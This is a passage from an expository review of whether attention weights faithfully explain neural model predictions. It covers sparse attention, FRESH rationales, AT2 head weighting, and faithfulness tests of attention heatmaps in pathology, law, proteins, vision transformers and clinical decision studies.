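Sparse attention in the BiLSTMs matches the importance of the hidden states almost perfectly, but its correlation with the importance of words clearly improves only on SST. Leave-one-out tests don't confirm that improvement, because the correlation on SST fell from 0.35 to 0.34 when they were used to measure importance.

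The near-perfect match is largely automatic. A hidden state with a weight of zero has no effect on the output, so it comes last in both rankings. If 10 of the 179 positions in a film review have any weight, 1,690 pairs contain one attended and one unattended position, and the two rankings agree on the order of every such pair. Only 45 pairs contain two attended positions. Even if the order of those ten by attention weight were random, tau would average about 0.97, because the version Meister and colleagues use adjusts for ties.

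Sparse attention over hidden states doesn't limit the model to a few input words, because each hidden state still mixes information from different words. For each hidden state, Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the influence of the input words was spread, from 0 for a single influential word to 1 for equal influence. On IMDB, the BiLSTM averaged 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. If a heatmap shows five dark words and the rest white, the dark words therefore mark five hidden states, each of which may depend on much of the review.

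They also conclude that as attention becomes sparser, the importance of the words for the prediction spreads more evenly, but their figures show the opposite. They report correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between this spread and the parameter that controls sparsity, and they define higher values of the parameter as sparser attention.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) gives some support to sparsity. It examines networks in which a "focus" component distributes attention and another component classifies the result. When the focus was wrong but the classification was right, the attention was usually not sparse. Forcing attention onto fewer positions could make such cases rarer, but it would not make the hidden states at those positions easier to interpret. Meister and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Marcos Treviso and André Martins in which sparsity did help, on a different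 measure of explanation.

### Predicting only from selected text

Sparse attention selects hidden states after the encoder has mixed the words. If a model selects the words first and encodes only those, nothing else in the text can reach the classifier. In 2020, the opponents from the original exchange jointly proposed such a method. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call it FRESH, and it has three steps:

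1. Train a BERT-type model on the full texts and use it to score the words of each text, for example by attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the stretch of text with the highest total score.
3. Train a second, separate model to predict the label from the selected text alone.

Earlier methods, beginning with one by Tao Lei and colleagues in 2016, trained the selector and the classifier together. This is difficult because the selector either keeps or drops each word, and gradients can't pass through that choice. The table compares F1 scores, using the better of the two selection rules for each method.

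| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC (is an answer about a passage true?) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

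The loss is small on long texts and large on SST, where 20% of a sentence is only three or four words. Selecting text by attention works better than selecting it by gradients on three of the five datasets. The attention scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because the explanation concerns the second model.

FRESH guarantees that the second model used only the selected text, but it doesn't identify which of the selected words mattered. The film reviews in Movies average 728 words, so a 30% selection contains about 218, and the second model can combine them in any way. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that it is hard to explain why FRESH selected a particular passage.

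The unexplained selection is a serious gap because the first model processes the whole text. Suppose a review contains the phrases "great acting", "dreadful plot" and "I walked out". The first model may select "dreadful plot" because it has also processed "I walked out". If someone deletes "I walked out", the first model may select "great acting" instead, which changes the prediction. The explanation is faithful to the second model but incomplete for the whole system, because it omits a phrase that decided the outcome.

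The selection might also encode the label, as the weights on meaningless tokens did in Bai and colleagues' experiment. Training the two models separately reduces this risk, because the first model isn't rewarded for sending signals to the second. But the first model has itself learned to predict the label, and its scores may favour text that supports its prediction. The second model might then receive only one side of the evidence in a mixed review.

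Because FRESH's design guarantees faithfulness, Jain and colleagues tested only plausibility. They asked people to classify 100 film reviews from the selected text alone. People classified 92% correctly with FRESH's continuous passages, 99% with passages that other people had marked as relevant, and 84% with random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, they were right 69% of the time with FRESH and 65% with random passages, so FRESH's choice of passage helped only a little.

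### Learning which heads to trust

These proposals all require training a new classifier. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and learn how to read its attention. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head h a coefficient wₕ and scores a source s (a word or sentence in the prompt) by

score(s) = Σₕ wₕAₕ(s)

where Aₕ(s) is the attention from the generated tokens to s, averaged over the generated tokens. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest of three field goals in a football game. One head in layer 19 attends to the three distances, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to apparently unrelated words. A simple average over heads would give all of them the same influence.

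To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed random halves of the sources by preventing every head from attending to them, and recorded how the probability of the model's original response changed. They adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the measured log-odds of the response. This took 32 removals on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

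They compared AT2 with gradients, average attention and a linear model fitted separately to each text using up to 256 removals. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured the drop in the log-probability of the response. The other checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat gradients and average attention, and it roughly matched the separately fitted model. It also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning, where it estimated which reasoning steps influenced the final answer.

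Both tests measure the effects of removal, which AT2 was trained to predict, but they used new texts. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 therefore generalises across texts, but its scores may not predict the effects of other interventions, such as replacing a word. AT2 also uses the same coefficients for every text, so a head that usually copies useful information keeps its high coefficient even in a text where it passes on almost nothing.

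The improvement in answers after cutting less important passages is more independent evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured it on HotpotQA, where each question comes with two relevant passages and several distractors. Selecting passages by AT2 score improved answers more than selecting them by average attention or by 32 removals per text. But the most useful passages are not always the most influential. If a distractor misled the model, a faithful method should score it highly, so the distractor would stay in the text and the answer would remain wrong. The better answers therefore show that AT2 finds relevant text well, but they are only indirect evidence that it identifies what influenced the original answer.

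Removing words can also give a language model input that its training did not prepare it for. Guide Labs' 2026 model Steerling-8B avoids this problem because it was trained on texts with hidden words.

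## Attention heatmaps in medicine, science and computer vision

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, and programs that assist them often produce heatmaps of the slide. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these heatmaps come from attention weights and that hardly anyone has tested whether they reflect what the models do. Researchers also use attention to explain predictions about patients' records and court cases, and to look for structure in proteins and images. In each field, it matters whether researchers checked a heatmap against the model or only against what an expert expected to see.

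### How a model pools the patches of a slide

A scanned slide has billions of pixels, too many for most networks to process at once, so the program cuts the tissue into small patches. Slides had about 10,000 patches on average in four datasets used in *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024). A pretrained network, the patch encoder, turns each patch n into a vector, which a further layer may turn into a hidden state hₙ. The rest works as in the film-review model, with patches in place of words. A softmax over the attention scores eₙ gives the weights aₙ, and the classifier receives the weighted average of the hidden states.

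Training uses one label per slide, such as "contains a metastasis", without marking the tumour's location. This is called multiple instance learning.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 patches show a tumour and their scores are 5 points above the rest. The tumour covers 0.5% of the tissue but receives 43% of the attention, so the heatmap shows a small dark spot on a pale slide.

In this simple design, no layer mixes information between patches, so the weight on a patch applies only to the tissue in that patch, unlike the weight on a word in a BiLSTM. But the patch contributes aₙ(θ · hₙ) to the score, and the heatmap shows only aₙ. Other designs pass the patches through transformer layers before pooling them, which mixes information between patches.

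The way researchers draw the heatmap can also mislead. *DTFD-MIL* (2022), which presents a method for classifying slides, includes a comparison that rescales each slide's weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Heatmaps of tumour-free slides then always have strongly highlighted regions. This is to be expected, because the weights of a healthy slide must also sum to 1, and rescaling makes its most attended patch as dark as a tumour, however little the weights differ.

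Such a region is a false alarm only if the reader takes attention to mean tumour. The model may have attended to a suspicious patch and correctly classified it as harmless. Comparing heatmaps with the known location of a tumour therefore tests whether they locate disease, not whether they are faithful. The same is true of the visual check in *M4* (2024). That paper presents a model with several "expert" components and reports that its attention identifies likely tumour regions more consistently than an older model's. *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues, 2024) treats the lack of a standard way to evaluate these maps as a problem in its own right.

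### Removing patches in order of attention

Hense and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing patches from a slide, starting with those an explanation ranked highest, and recording the model's probability for the class it had originally predicted. A smaller area under the resulting curve means that the probability fell earlier and the ranking was better. They compared attention with several other methods, including two that did well. "Single" gives the model one patch at a time and uses its prediction as that patch's importance. The other is their own version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova recommended over attention.

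| Model and task | Random order | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling, metastasis | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Simple pooling, type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Simple pooling, papillomavirus (HPV) infection | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Simple pooling, mutation of the TP53 gene | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, metastasis | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
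| Transformer, type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, HPV infection | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, mutation of the TP53 gene | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Hense and colleagues conclude that attention is not faithful outside simple tumour detection, though their results are slightly more favourable to attention than this suggests. Attention is clearly better than a random order for TP53 mutations, and with the transformer it also beats Single on that task. But it is far behind LRP throughout, and barely better than chance for HPV infection.

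For one of their slides, the model wrongly predicted that a head and neck tumour was free of HPV. The LRP heatmap showed evidence for an infection at the tumour's border, where a pathologist found many immune cells, and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. The attention heatmap could not show that the two regions supported opposite predictions, so a doctor using it could miss the conflict.

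In the simple design, this test is equivalent to the erasure test that Serrano and Smith used on texts. Removing patch n and recomputing the softmax changes every other weight aₘ to aₘ/(1 − aₙ), just as rescaling does, and no hidden state carries traces of the missing patch. The altered slide is also less unnatural than a text with missing words, because these models are built to accept any number of patches. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removal therefore avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs altogether. That seems too strong, since a slide reduced to its least attended 5% may still be unlike anything in the training data.

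Their 2026 study extended the comparison to 60 combinations of ten datasets, two patch encoders and three types of model. The tasks included predicting classes, continuous quantities and survival. For each heatmap, they removed patches from the highest score down and from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. They then ranked six methods and a random order from 1 (best) to 7 on every slide. Single averaged 1.8, LRP 2.1 and Integrated Gradients 2.8. The other three methods, including attention, averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and in some settings attention was hardly distinguishable from the random order.

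As in Serrano and Smith's erasures, attention is at a disadvantage because it has no sign. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from a slide with three kinds of tissue:

| Tissue | Share of attention | Score θ · hₙ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive tumour | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Immune cells | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The total score is 0. If tumour and immune patches have equal weights and are removed alternately, the score stays near 0 almost to the end. Removing the other tissue first doesn't change it. Attention gets about the same result as a random order, even though it highlights the only two regions that matter. A signed method would remove all the tumour patches first, and the score would drop to −2. This difference may be why attention did relatively better in classification than in the other tasks. Ranking patches by the size of their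 effect, regardless of direction, would show how much of the gap remains.

A reader who takes a dark region as a sign of high risk is still confused. A more serious problem is that Single, which was the best method for these models, does not use the attention weights at all. When a simple pooling model receives only one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 whatever its attention score.

### A metastasis detector that does not need the metastasis

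Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, removed chosen tissue to find out what a prediction depends on. They trained metastasis detectors with six different patch encoders on slides in which experts had outlined the tumours. The best detector, which used an encoder called UNI, classified every test slide correctly. (They had picked it from five training runs by its test results, so the perfect score is slightly flattering.)

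Next they took the slides with metastases and removed every patch that touched a tumour. A detector that relies on tumour cells should then report no metastasis. The UNI detector still reported one in 27% of these slides, and in 41% of those that had contained large metastases. The false reports became rarer as the researchers removed more of the tissue around the tumour. They hypothesise that a metastasis alters the surrounding tissue and that the model has learned to recognise these changes.

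An attention heatmap that marked the tumour as dark would have reassured a pathologist about this detector. The tumour could even have been enough for the prediction, as one sentence was in the three-sentence review. But the heatmap would not have shown that the detector often made the same prediction when the tumour was removed. Whether this matters depends on the use. Altered tissue may be a legitimate clue when the patient has a metastasis, but dangerous to rely on when the tissue has changed for another reason.

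In models that predict how long patients will live, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found that highly attended regions sometimes affected the prediction in a counterintuitive way. This is consistent with the fact that attention weights don't show whether a region raises or lowers the prediction.

Some researchers have responded by changing the models. In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measure how much attention contributes to a slide's prediction and include this contribution in the training objective. Removing the most attended patches is then a less independent test, because training has rewarded something close to what the test measures. No heatmap shows how a model combines evidence from different regions. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) address this in *Symb-xMIL* by measuring how closely a model's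 behaviour follows readable decision rules.

### Patient records and court cases

RETAIN, a well-known attention model for health records introduced by Edward Choi and colleagues in 2016, predicts heart failure from the diagnoses and treatments recorded at a patient's earlier visits. To explain a prediction, its designers multiplied the attention weights by each diagnosis's learned vector and the classifier's parameters, rather than using the raw weights. This gives every diagnosis a signed contribution, and the contributions add up to the score. The method avoids the two-factor problem, but the contributions don't show how the score would change if a diagnosis were deleted, because the networks that compute the weights also use that diagnosis and would produce different weights without it. In Mullenbach and colleagues' study of diagnosis codes for clinical notes, the physician's ratings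 measured only plausibility.

In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) use a description of a case's facts to predict which laws apply. They cite both Jain and Wallace and the reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and side with the view that attention gives at least a partial explanation.

Their model encodes each sentence separately and has three attention heads for each law. The explanation is the sentence with the most attention in each head, so it has one to three sentences. For the Indian law against theft from a building, for example, the model selected a sentence about a complainant finding his storeroom open and his machinery gone. This explanation is plausible, and Pawar and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions depended on the selected sentences. They removed those sentences and counted how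 often the prediction disappeared, then gave the model only those sentences and counted how often it remained.

| Dataset | Average sentences per case | Prediction lost without the explanation | Prediction kept with the explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian courts, 100 sections of the penal code | 57 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 72 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

These are tests of faithfulness. In the Indian cases, removing at most three sentences eliminated over two fifths of the predictions. This result is less impressive than it first appears, because Pawar and colleagues did not also remove random sentences for comparison, as Serrano and Smith had done. More than half of the model's predictions on the Indian cases were wrong, and many may have been so uncertain that a small change could reverse them.

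The European result needs a control even more. There are only ten articles to choose from, so a few random sentences might often be enough to suggest the right one. Pawar and colleagues think the removals had little effect because long case descriptions are repetitive. If so, the selected sentences are sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, and a lawyer who found an error in one of them could not conclude that correcting it would change the prediction.

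For comparison, they had language models write explanations in prose. Two of the co-authors rated each explanation from 0 to 2. The averages were between 1.71 and 1.95, but such ratings measure only plausibility.

### Hypotheses that other data can check

Scientists often want to learn about nature from a model and don't care how it reached its prediction. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, for example, trained a transformer to predict the total activity of a gene in a small region of breast cancer tissue. They then compared its heatmaps with measurements of the gene's activity in each patch, which the model had never received.

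For the gene FASN, the heatmaps from LRP, Integrated Gradients and Single had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention did worse for both genes. The experiment covers only four slides and two genes. It also doesn't test faithfulness directly, because a model might estimate a gene's activity from neighbouring tissue where the gene is inactive. A faithful heatmap would then highlight that tissue and correlate badly with the measurements.

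An unfaithful heatmap can still point to something true, which is why scientists can use attention without settling the debate. If a heatmap suggests that a gene is active in one corner of a slide, a measurement can confirm the activity, though not that the model relied on that corner. Unfaithful heatmaps may waste laboratory time on bad suggestions, but they don't invalidate the confirmed ones.

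Protein language models, the best-known case, learn to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence. Two amino acids far apart in the sequence may touch once the protein has folded, and such pairs tend to evolve together, so each helps to predict the other. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues found attention heads that connect touching pairs far more often than expected by chance. Roshan Rao and colleagues then used as few as 20 proteins of known structure to fit a simple formula that predicts contacts in other proteins from the attention weights of all heads. These predictions can be checked against known structures, but that doesn't test whether a particular head influenced how the model filled in a particular amino acid.

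The same reasoning applies to models of single cells, but checking attention against outside evidence is harder. scGPT, which Haotian Cui and colleagues published in 2024, learns from measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. Its developers used the attention between genes to infer which genes regulate which others, and compared some of the results with a database of where regulatory proteins bind to DNA. But genes can be active together without either one regulating the other, for example because a third gene controls both. Attending to such partners helps a model fill in missing gene activity. To show that attention adds something, researchers would have to show that it identifies true regulators better than a plain correlation between the genes does. Switching a gene off in the laboratory and observing the others is a stronger test.

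### Artefact tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a hidden state for each. Its heatmaps usually show how much attention a special classification token gives to each patch. In some models the heatmaps outline the main object quite well, but in others bright spots appear in empty parts of the background, such as the sky.

Timothée Darcet and colleagues traced these spots in 2023 to hidden-state vectors about ten times as long as normal, at around 2% of the positions. They occurred mostly in patches that looked much like their neighbours. Simple classifiers trained on these vectors were worse than those trained on normal ones at identifying where the patch was or what it looked like, but better at identifying the content of the whole image. The researchers concluded that the model discards the local information in redundant patches and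 uses the space to store information about the whole image. The artefacts therefore differ from those attention sinks in language models that pass on almost no information.

The heatmap therefore correctly shows that the model attends to that position. It is misleading only because it suggests that the sky matters, when the hidden state there no longer describes the sky. This is an extreme form of the mixing problem in text encoders.

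Darcet and colleagues then trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch. The long hidden states disappeared from the image patches, and the heatmaps became much smoother. In 2025, Nick Jiang and colleagues showed that retraining isn't necessary. They found a small set of neurons that produces the long hidden states and redirected their activity to an extra token while the model was running. This cleaned up the heatmaps in much the same way.

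A cleaner heatmap is easier to read, but it isn't necessarily a more complete account of the prediction. The information about the whole image has moved to the registers, which a map of the patches leaves out. If the classification token takes 30% of its information from registers, the map doesn't show where that 30% came from. Reporting the attention to the registers alongside the map would at least show how much the map omits.

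### Effects on people's decisions

Doctors may want explanations for a different reason than developers do. Chaszczewicz cites a 2019 survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their decisions. A plausible heatmap serves that purpose even if it is unfaithful. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn that experts may interpret a heatmap to fit their expectations.

In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a bad model. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heatmaps added to the biased predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the 2.2-point difference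 was small enough to be due to chance.

These heatmaps came from gradients rather than attention, so the experiment doesn't compare the two. The result is still discouraging for attention heatmaps, because it shows that a heatmap can fail to protect users even when it could show them that a model relies on the wrong things. An unfaithful heatmap might not show them this at all.

Regulators have so far addressed the subject in general terms. In June 2024, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators ask for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance and, where available, its logic. The principles don't specify a test that a heatmap must pass before a manufacturer can present it as the device's reasoning.
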